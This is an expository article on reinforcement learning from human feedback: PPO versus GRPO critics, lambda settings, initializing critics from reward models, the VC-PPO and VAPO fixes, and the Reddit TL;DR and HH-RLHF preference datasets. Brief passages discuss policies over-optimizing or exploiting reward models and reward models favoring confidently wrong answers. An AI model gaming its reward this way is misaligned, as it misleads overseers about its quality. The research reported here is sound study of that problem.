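In November 2026, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University published a much broader comparison, covering more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, the task and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. Both methods used the same policy objective and number of sampled answers per update, and differed mainly in how they calculated credit.

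To keep the reliance on the critic similar for answers of different lengths, the team set lambda from the length $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic. For the first token of a long answer, the actual outcome gets a weight of about 0.005 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 14 percent when it is 0.5 and 51 percent when it is 1.5. The table shows average test scores for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter agent that completed tasks in a computer terminal.

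| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | PPO, lighter ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | PPO, lightest ($\alpha$ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
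| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, but only matched the other versions. For the terminal agent, which could take up to 64 turns and use 65,536 tokens, GRPO needed 2,048 answers per update to match PPO.

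The explanation is that a larger batch averages out noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues measured how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected match is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the match with unlimited samples and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose PPO has a $c$ of 0.8 and a $\nu$ of 100, while GRPO has a $c$ of 1 and a $\nu$ of 1,000. With 100 answers, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500 answers.

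Longer tasks are noisier because a single reward covers more actions. The team showed this most directly with Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging a pole upright. GRPO overtook PPO with heavy reliance on its critic at 4 trajectories per update when episodes lasted 5 actions, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah, a harder running task, PPO with lighter reliance on its critic still led at 200 actions, even with the largest batch.

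The critic reduced total computation only when the compute budget was small. For the terminal agent, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Preliminary training for the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, but PPO's total would still be far lower than GRPO's. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 percent less computation.

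The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The critics also had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Removing this information made little difference in mathematics, where test scores changed by at most 0.3 points. The team didn't report the same check for the terminal agent.

### Critics that miss changes within an answer

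In theory, a critic's main advantage over a group average is that it can tell which part of an answer helped. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues found that standard critics are bad at this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and stopped 64 of its answers at 19 points each. From each point, they had the model finish the answer 128 to 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply between points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

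One cause is the way the critic learns. Under the team's settings, the critic's target at every token is the final reward $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average prediction over an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

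The second part penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions within the answer. Suppose the true chance of success is 20 percent during the first half of a correct answer and 80 percent during the second. A critic that predicts these chances exactly has a loss of 0.34 on this answer, while one that predicts 50 percent throughout has a loss of 0.25. With unlimited data, the accurate critic would have the lower loss overall, because most answers with a 20 percent chance of success would go on to fail. In practice, the same partial answer rarely appears twice in training. Neighboring partial answers are also nearly identical, so training on every token repeats almost the same update many times.

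The team solved this by training the critic at only three widely spaced points in each answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4B, general reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8B, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8B, general reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

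The gain depended on the spacing. With three randomly placed points, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 percent in mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. The gain over PPO in mathematics shrank from 8 percentage points for the smaller model to 2 for the larger one, so it may not carry over to much bigger models.

These results help explain why developers lost so little by dropping the critic. When lambda is 1, a critic whose predictions barely change from token to token gives every token nearly the same credit. GRPO does much the same without the second model that a critic requires. A critic can still help when samples are scarce. Because PPO doesn't need several answers to each prompt, a batch of the same size can cover up to 16 times as many problems as in Wei and colleagues' GRPO runs.

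### Whether the choice suited its time

Stiennon and colleagues had a specific reason for making the critic a separate network, and they tested that choice. Santacroce and colleagues later got a similar result with a different model. The decision to use a critic at all has less support. The critic came with PPO, and the 2020 experiment compared two kinds of critic but included no version without one.

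The critic suited the conditions of the early work reasonably well. The teams trained on batches of 256 to 1,024 answers, and in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, PPO with lighter reliance on the critic was still slightly ahead at 256. But shorter answers favor methods without a critic, and Reddit summaries are much shorter than solutions to mathematics problems. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that the early teams could have dropped the critic without producing worse summaries. The main drawback of keeping it was the memory it used.

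The inherited lambda of 0.95 became a bigger problem as answers grew longer. For a 48-token summary, it corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.4, close to one of the settings that did well in 2026. For a 4,096-token solution, it corresponds to about 0.005, a twentieth of the lowest value that Wei and colleagues tested, and GRPO overtook PPO even at that lowest value. A researcher who kept lambda at 0.95 for long reasoning could easily have mistaken the effects of this setting for evidence that critics don't work.

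Training without a critic has since also become a default. It spread through work on reasoning problems that a model answers in a single turn, but developers now also train agents on long tasks where each attempt takes a lot of compute. The terminal experiments resemble those long tasks, and in them the best PPO version beat GRPO by 5.9 points with 512 attempts per update.

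## What the reward model and the critic are initialized from

Reward models and critics start from the weights of an existing language model. In the recipe that many later projects copied, the reward model starts from the SFT model, and the critic starts from the reward model. The reward model's starting point seems to matter little, but starting the critic from the reward model introduced an error that did little visible harm to short summaries and later ruined training on long answers.

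### The reward model's starting point

Ziegler and colleagues initialized the reward model from the pretrained language model, not from the policy. To explain this choice, they refer readers to a passage about overfitting, but that passage explains only why the two models could not share one network. A separate reward model initialized as a copy of the policy would not have had this problem.

The fixed starting point did make retraining simple. When labelers kept comparing new outputs during reinforcement learning, the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained weights and making one pass over all the labels collected so far. If the team had continued from the previous reward model instead, the model would have trained on the earliest labels 20 times.

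Stiennon and colleagues initialized the reward model from the SFT model and gave no reason. They found that the output layer's random initial weights and the order of the training data both affected the result, so they trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on held-out comparisons.

The InstructGPT reward model was initialized from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, mostly tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. OpenAI wrote in an appendix that it chose this starting point "mostly for historical reasons" and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results, but it published no figures for the comparison.

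Later researchers copied the simpler account in the InstructGPT paper's main text. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open chat models, cites InstructGPT for initializing its reward models from the SFT model, although the final InstructGPT reward model was not initialized that way. The mix-up is probably harmless, since the different starting points gave similar results, but it shows that a default can come from a paper's summary of a method rather than from the method the team used.

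### Size and training length

The InstructGPT paper used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly because the critic was initialized from the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. Running PPO with a reward model and critic of that size would also have taken far more computation. In preliminary experiments, smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

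Larger reward models predict people's choices better. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that doubling the size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 points for doubling the training data. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters takes almost five doublings, which would add nearly 9 points at 1.8 points each. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, so the real gain would probably have been smaller.

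Hugging Face saw a similar trend in its 2024 reproduction.

| Reward model size | Accuracy on human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

Both projects made the reward model the same size as the policy, so the larger policies also learned from more accurate reward models. It is unclear how much of their advantage came from their own size. The smallest reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than it agreed, which may help explain why GPT-3.5 rated two of the smallest policies so poorly. The InstructGPT team avoided this problem by using one reward model for every policy, citing easier comparison as a reason. But a small reward model may limit a large policy. In Leo Gao and colleagues' over-optimization experiments, larger reward models let the policy train further before quality declined.

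All the early teams trained the reward model for a single epoch. Ziegler and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting a small amount of human data. The InstructGPT team later tested the choice and found that extra epochs quickly made the reward model worse on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference.

InstructGPT's single epoch of reward model training is easy to copy incorrectly. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. InstructGPT batched the pairs by prompt, so all the pairs from one prompt contributed to the same update. If the pairs are shuffled individually instead, the model may train on the same answer in eight separate updates within one epoch, which brings back some of the repetition that a single epoch avoids.

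The InternLM2 team also trained for one epoch to prevent overfitting, although it had up to 2.4 million preference pairs, compared with about 33,000 training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. The team didn't report trying a second epoch. Overfitting is usually less of a risk with more data, so the InstructGPT result may not apply at that scale.

### Early comparisons of critics

The reward model was a natural starting point for the critic because both read a text and produce a single number related to the reward. Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor the InstructGPT team reported testing another, but three later teams compared it with the SFT model.

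AlpacaFarm (2023) followed InstructGPT's description because OpenAI had not released the code. In preliminary experiments, initializing the critic from the reward model worked "much better" than initializing it from the SFT model, but these experiments measured how far PPO raised the reward model's score, not whether the answers were better.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that the two starting points for the critic led to similar results and differed only in how stable training was at first. They considered the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" because it judges a complete answer, while a critic has to make a prediction at every step. Pretraining the critic on the policy's answers before the policy starts to change made PPO more stable, and they recommended it.

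The InternLM2 team compared a critic initialized from the reward model with one initialized from the SFT model. The critic initialized from the reward model made larger errors for about the first 20 iterations of PPO, but after that it made smaller errors and the policy earned higher rewards. The team suspected that the larger early errors came from a basic difference between the reward model's task and the critic's. Its final recipe still initialized the critic from the reward model, but trained the critic alone for the first 50 iterations.

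For chat models, the evidence either supported the inherited choice or showed little difference. The large early errors were a reason for caution, but they soon disappeared.

### The hidden error

The early errors come from how researchers train a reward model. Its output layer produces a number after every token, but the loss uses only the last number, so training does nothing to make the earlier ones meaningful.

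Hugging Face printed a reward model's outputs for a summary written by one of its 1-billion-parameter policies. The output was −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 after the final question mark and 0.65 after the end-of-text token, which is the only real score. The rise of 5.5 points from the first token to the last is more than three times the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' final scores. Outputs before the end were almost always negative for every policy and reward model the team examined.

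A critic initialized from this reward model starts with the same outputs, but PPO treats each one as a prediction of the final reward. A good critic's predictions would start near the policy's average score and change only when the text became more or less promising. The inherited predictions start far too low and rise as the answer nears completion, even if the text is unremarkable.

PPO treats each rise in the critic's prediction as evidence that the latest token was a good choice. Suppose a four-token answer gets a final reward of 0, the policy's average, so each token should get a credit of about 0. The critic's predictions start at −4 and rise by 1 with each token. With lambda at 0.95, the credits are as follows.

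| Token | Prediction before the token | Surprise | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 3.71 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every token gets too much credit, and the earliest gets the most. This can also reward the policy for stopping early. If the policy ends an answer while the critic's prediction is still very low, the final reward looks like a large improvement, and PPO makes stopping there more likely. The boost is much smaller for a long answer that ends after the prediction has risen.

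Hugging Face described the pattern in 2024 but did not treat it as a fault. It cited earlier evidence that starting the critic from the reward model improves the policy's first updates, and noted that the critic learns to predict the final reward during training. Its summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so they had little room to get shorter.

The damage became clear when researchers trained models to write long chains of thought before answering. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, a paper from ByteDance, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that ordinary PPO made their model's answers much shorter and less accurate soon after training began. Their reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so it did not favor short reasoning. Plotting each token's credit against its position, they found that earlier tokens systematically got more credit. They traced this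 to the critic's starting weights, and attributed the critic's low predictions for early tokens to the reward model's tendency to score incomplete answers poorly.

### How lambda preserved the error

Training should gradually correct a critic's bad predictions, but a lambda of 0.95 makes this very slow for long answers. In standard PPO, lambda sets both the credit for each token and the target that the critic learns to predict. This target mixes the actual final reward with the critic's own later predictions. For a token $k$ steps before the reward, the actual reward has a weight of

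$$\lambda^k$$

With lambda at 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 tokens.

| Distance from the final reward | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 0.99 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tokens | 8.5% | 62% | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | $5 \times 10^{-21}$% | 0.004% | 100% |

At the start of a 48-token summary, the critic still learns a little from the actual score. A thousand tokens before the end, the score's weight in the critic's target is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, which is lost in rounding. The target there is almost entirely the critic's own later predictions, which have the same inherited error. Over many updates, the predictions near the end improve and then serve as targets for earlier ones, so information about the real reward can still spread backward. But the biased credit may have shortened the policy's answers by then.

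Yuan and colleagues traced the lambda value of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total varies a lot, so it helps to rely partly on the critic's predictions. A language model usually gets one well-defined reward at the end, so the critic has much less noise to avoid. The original reason for setting lambda below 1 therefore applies only weakly to training the critic.

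### Two remedies

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and named the result VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO.

- **Value pretraining:** they froze the policy, had it write answers and trained the critic to predict the actual rewards, with lambda at 1. They started reinforcement learning only once the critic's predictions were accurate.
- **Separate lambdas:** during reinforcement learning, they kept lambda at 1 for the critic's targets but used a lower value, 0.95 by default, for the policy's credit. The policy still benefited from less noisy updates, while the critic learned from real outcomes.

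They tested the method on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of the required answer format. The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and programming problems from Codeforces. The table gives the percentage solved in a single attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

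| Method | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate lambdas | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | Not reported | Not reported |

At the shorter token limit, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. The paper's summary gives a larger improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, because it compares the 5.6 with the score from a run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. At that longer limit, the results table lists AIME scores of 48.8 for VC-PPO and 38.9 for GRPO, although the two were within a point of each other on GPQA.

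PPO trailed GRPO by 30 points on AIME with the inherited settings but led by 6 points after the two changes. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6-point lead is much less certain than the 30-point deficit.

The team also varied the policy's lambda while keeping the critic's at 1.

| Policy's lambda | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The inherited lambda of 0.95 thus worked well for the policy, even though a low lambda harms the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that a lambda of 1 gave the highest reward in dialogue, but long reasoning is noisier, so the policy may benefit more from the critic's predictions. The InternLM2 team had also found that 0.99 gave higher rewards than smaller values.

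The length of the pretraining mattered too. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspected that critics overfit when trained for too long. The critic's errors fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpreted the quick phase as an adjustment to the scale of the rewards and the slow phase as learning which tokens help.

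The experiments do not fully separate the effects of value pretraining and separate lambdas. The main results include no run without value pretraining. The run without separate lambdas has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with both lambdas at 1, so it was probably the same setup. If so, it shows the harm of raising the policy's lambda to 1, not of training the critic with 0.95.

### VAPO and later tests

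*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, filled in most of the missing comparisons a month later. It combined value pretraining and separate lambdas with five other changes to PPO, again using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but without supervised examples. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Three runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The team then removed one change at a time.

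| Change removed | AIME score without it | Drop from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Separate lambdas | 33 | 27 |
| Lambda that depends on answer length | 45 | 15 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 46 | 14 |
| Equal weight for every token in a batch | 53 | 7 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 | 6 |
| Sixteen answers per prompt instead of one | 55 | 5 |

Removing the changes that corrected the critic caused the two largest drops in score. Without value pretraining, the answers collapsed as they did under ordinary PPO, and the other six changes together added only 6 points. The drops for all seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the method's total gain, so the changes depend on one another. The 49-point drop from removing value pretraining therefore doesn't measure what it contributes by itself.

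*VAPO* also introduced the length-based formula for lambda that Wei and colleagues used in their 2026 comparison of PPO and GRPO. The ByteDance team set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and applied the formula only to the policy's credit. Lambda is then 0.8 for a 100-token answer, 0.95 for a 400-token answer and 0.9975 for an 8,000-token answer, so the inherited value of 0.95 suits answers of about 400 tokens. Even at 8,000 tokens, training relies heavily on the critic, because the final reward has a weight of only about two parts in a billion at the first token. This works only if the critic is accurate, which may be why its pretraining mattered so much.

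Both papers come from ByteDance and use the same base model, and the scores for DAPO and for DeepSeek's method came from earlier reports. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project provides a partial check. According to *VAPO*, that project's team trained with PPO using actual outcomes instead of the usual lambda-weighted estimates, and its results were comparable to those of methods without a critic. PPO can therefore work on long reasoning without all of ByteDance's changes, at least when lambda doesn't shrink the final reward.

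Zheng and colleagues recommended value pretraining 20 months before the 2025 VC-PPO paper, and the InternLM2 team had also used it by then. In the VC-PPO paper, Yuan and colleagues cited Zheng's paper as an example of the common practice of starting the critic from the reward model. However, Zheng's final recipe also pretrained the critic, which corrected for that starting point.

In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the original choice looks like second-degree path dependence, because the harm appeared on a kind of task that nobody was training language models to do in 2020. Keeping that choice after 2023 is closer to third-degree, because an easy remedy was available. But until researchers began training models on long reasoning, the published benefit of that remedy was smoother training, which was a weak reason to change a method that worked.

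More recent evidence suggests that pretraining matters more than the critic's original weights. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studies generative critics, which write out their reasoning before they predict a reward. The standard version went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to make its predictions accurate. Skipping the fine-tuning and starting directly from the base model raised the average squared error only from 0.051 to 0.056, though the length of the critic's reasoning fluctuated more. The experiment did not include a critic that started from a reward model, so it can't show whether that starting point still helps once the critic has been pretrained.

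## Reddit summarization as the test task, and how its preferences were collected

Later projects copied a beta of 0.05, a lambda of 0.95 and a separate critic from Stiennon and colleagues, whose experiments with these settings were on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. Many researchers also adopted the task, because OpenAI released its human comparisons and testing a new method on existing data is much cheaper than hiring labelers. The way OpenAI collected those comparisons also affected how later methods were trained.

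### Why Reddit posts and not news articles

In 2020, researchers more often tested summarization on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using the "highlights" that the sites printed with each article as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit mainly because copying the first three sentences of a news article did so well as a summary. Their labelers gave those sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the highlights 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50 percent longer than the highlights, but the team estimated that they would still have scored 5.68 at the same length.

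To rule out a labeling error, the researchers looked at 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article, and a model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have learned both faults.

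The same labelers rated summaries copied from Reddit posts poorly. Ziegler and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. Their labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for news articles. The two projects filtered posts differently and allowed summaries of different lengths, but the labelers were probably the main reason for the different results. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labelers mostly checked for copying, which is a quick way to find an accurate summary. Reddit summarization was therefore the harder task only if labelers judged the summaries carefully.

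### The data and the effect of length

The original TL;DR dataset has about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts about subjects such as suicide. They also limited the length of the posts and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169. About two thirds of these are about relationships, including the 54 percent that come from r/relationships. The forums for personal finance, legal advice and jobs together account for less than 5 percent.

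The team recognized that this might make its models too specialized, so it also had them summarize news articles without further training. What they had learned evidently applied beyond relationship posts, because the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though it wrote much shorter ones.

OpenAI reported releasing 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Hugging Face counted 92,858 in the training part of the release when it reproduced the work in 2024, and later papers often give the larger number.

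Both RLHF models wrote better summaries than the Reddit users, according to the labelers, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did best. Its summaries got a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the Reddit users' own. But RLHF had also taught the models to write longer summaries, close to the 48-token limit. To measure how much this helped, the team fitted a model that predicts which of two summaries a labeler will choose:

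$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\!\left(q_i - q_j + c\,\log\frac{L_i}{L_j}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the policy that wrote each summary, $L$ is the summary's length and $c$ measures how much labelers favor length. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and only quality matters. After this adjustment, the larger RLHF model beat the Reddit users' summaries in about 65 percent of comparisons, down about 5 percentage points. Length explained about a third of the model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

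Adjusting for length may overcorrect, because a summary that covers more of the post usually needs more words, and coverage is what RLHF improved most. Still, a later method that wins on TL;DR without a length adjustment could be winning partly because its summaries use more of the 48 tokens.

### How the task became a standard test

TL;DR was one of the tests in the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to a passage reprinted in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), the DPO team generated summaries for the test posts and measured how often these beat the reference summaries. It chose this measure because automatic scores based on word overlap can correlate poorly with people's preferences. This gave anyone comparing a new method with DPO a reason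 to use the same posts and measure.

By 2024, Hugging Face described TL;DR as one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF methods. Hugging Face chose the task for its own reproduction because short posts and summaries make training fast, and because a bad summary is easy to recognize, while 800 lines of generated code are hard to judge. A bad summary usually leaves out something important or makes something up.

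Some recent experiments closely follow the earlier ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on a million generated summaries, the same number as in 2020, and limited them to 50 tokens. It used the same learning rate as the Hugging Face reproduction, $3 \times 10^{-6}$. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) also used a Pythia model of that size, while *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used Google's Gemma models.

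Other researchers use the same posts for a different task. *SAW* (2026), which studies how to balance several rewards at once, allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, more than 20 times the original limit. With that much room, the model has to learn to keep its summaries short.

Most of these papers also use a language model as the judge, where Stiennon and colleagues used people, and the choice of model has a large effect on the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) had three models judge the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies. The table shows how often each judge preferred the policies' summaries to the references.

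| Training method | Skywork | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| SignCert-PO (the paper's own method) | 60.0% | 78.5% | 43.7% |

All three judges ranked the two methods in the same order, so comparisons within one paper can be sound. But win rates from papers with different judges are not comparable, so a policy that scores 78.5 percent in one paper and one that scores 43.7 percent in another could be equally good.

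### Anthropic's dialogue data

The other common test set from this period is HH-RLHF, the helpful and harmless comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, producing about four comparisons in a typical conversation. They chose the better reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.

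| | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize one post | Reply in a conversation |
| Comparisons collected | 64,832, according to the paper | About 162,000 |
| Guidance for labelers | Detailed instructions and regular feedback | Mostly their own judgment |
| Agreement with researchers | 73 to 77% | About 63% |
| How to check an answer | Read the post | Often requires outside knowledge |

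Anthropic deliberately gave the labelers more freedom, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. As a side effect, early models learned to respond to anything sensitive by recommending professional help.

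A method can do well on one of these datasets and badly on the other. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, PPO raised the win rate on TL;DR from 48.5 to 57.3 percent but lowered it on HH-RLHF from 46.2 to 45.5 percent. PPO was only a baseline in that paper and may not have been well tuned. Even if it was poorly tuned, testing it only on TL;DR would not have revealed a problem.

### What a summarization test can and cannot show

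TL;DR is a good test of whether a method can improve short answers with a learned reward. It is also useful for studying over-optimization, since readers can usually tell that a summary that exploits the reward model is bad. Each experiment takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it with several random seeds, which is rarely possible with large models.

Reddit summarization is a poor test of how well a training method works on long answers. In generalized advantage estimation, a lambda of 0.95 works well at 48 tokens but can ruin training at several thousand. Experiments on Reddit summaries would not have revealed this because the summaries are too short.

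TL;DR also has only one turn, so it can't be used to test whether a model remembers an earlier instruction or asks about something unclear. HH-RLHF contains whole conversations, but the DPO paper tested only single-turn dialogue. *TokenRatio* (2026) used both datasets and added MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. However, that benchmark gives the model a fixed conversation history at each turn, so the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

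For alignment research, the most important thing Reddit summarization leaves out is answers that labelers can't check. A labeler can compare a 48-token summary with a post of at most 512 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues described invented facts in summaries as low-risk and easy to spot, and said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. HH-RLHF comes somewhat closer to this problem. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

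The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other confidently explains the process but says there are 270 electors, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply themselves, so it was unlike the model-written replies in the training data, but the result shows that a reward model can favor an answer that only sounds informed.

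Results on simpler tasks don't always carry over to general instructions. For their AlpacaFarm simulator, Dubois and colleagues compared six ways of learning from human preferences on instructions such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression. PPO raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 44 to 55 percent, but several methods that had worked on simpler tasks did less well.

Model size can also change the result. With the 1-billion-parameter policy in the table of judges above, SignCert-PO led Dr. GRPO by 50 percentage points according to GPT-4.1 Nano. When *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeated the comparison with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were 89.0 and 87.3 percent. The larger experiment had only one seed and a different source of preference labels, so model size may not be the whole explanation. But with both methods near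 90 percent, it is hard to tell from this task which is better.

### Best of four or better of two

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four answers. Reading the post takes much of a labeler's time, and a choice among four gives more information per reading because it ranks one answer above three others. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked their preference on a 9-point scale of confidence.

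The raw agreement rates of the two projects are hard to compare, because two people who choose at random agree 25 percent of the time with four options and 50 percent with two. A simple correction is to divide the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the 61 percent agreement between researchers in 2019, this gives $(61-25)/(100-25)$, or 48 percent.

| Who is compared | Ziegler, four options | Corrected for chance | Stiennon, two options | Corrected for chance |
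|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Researcher and labeler | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two labelers | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |

The researchers were about as consistent in both projects, so the task had not become much easier, but the labelers improved a great deal. These rates come from different samples of summaries, and the 2019 paper reports agreement between researchers and labelers as 46 percent in its main text and 38 percent in its appendix. The improvement is large with either number.

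OpenAI trained the workers who compared summaries, shared a chat room with them, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the least reliable. Even with these measures, people disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Some of this disagreement came from haste or misunderstanding, since researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95 percent of the time.

The team usually collected only one label for each pair. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but it would have cut the number of pairs to a third. Quantity seems to have mattered more than quality, since leaving out low-confidence labels, or labels from workers who often disagreed with the researchers, generally made the reward model worse.

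A single label becomes less informative as models improve. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, two labelers agreed 71 percent of the time. When both came from the RLHF model, they agreed about 60 percent of the time, give or take about 6 points. Bai and colleagues saw the same trend in dialogue, where their reward model's accuracy fell from 74 percent on replies from their first models to 67 percent on replies from their best ones.

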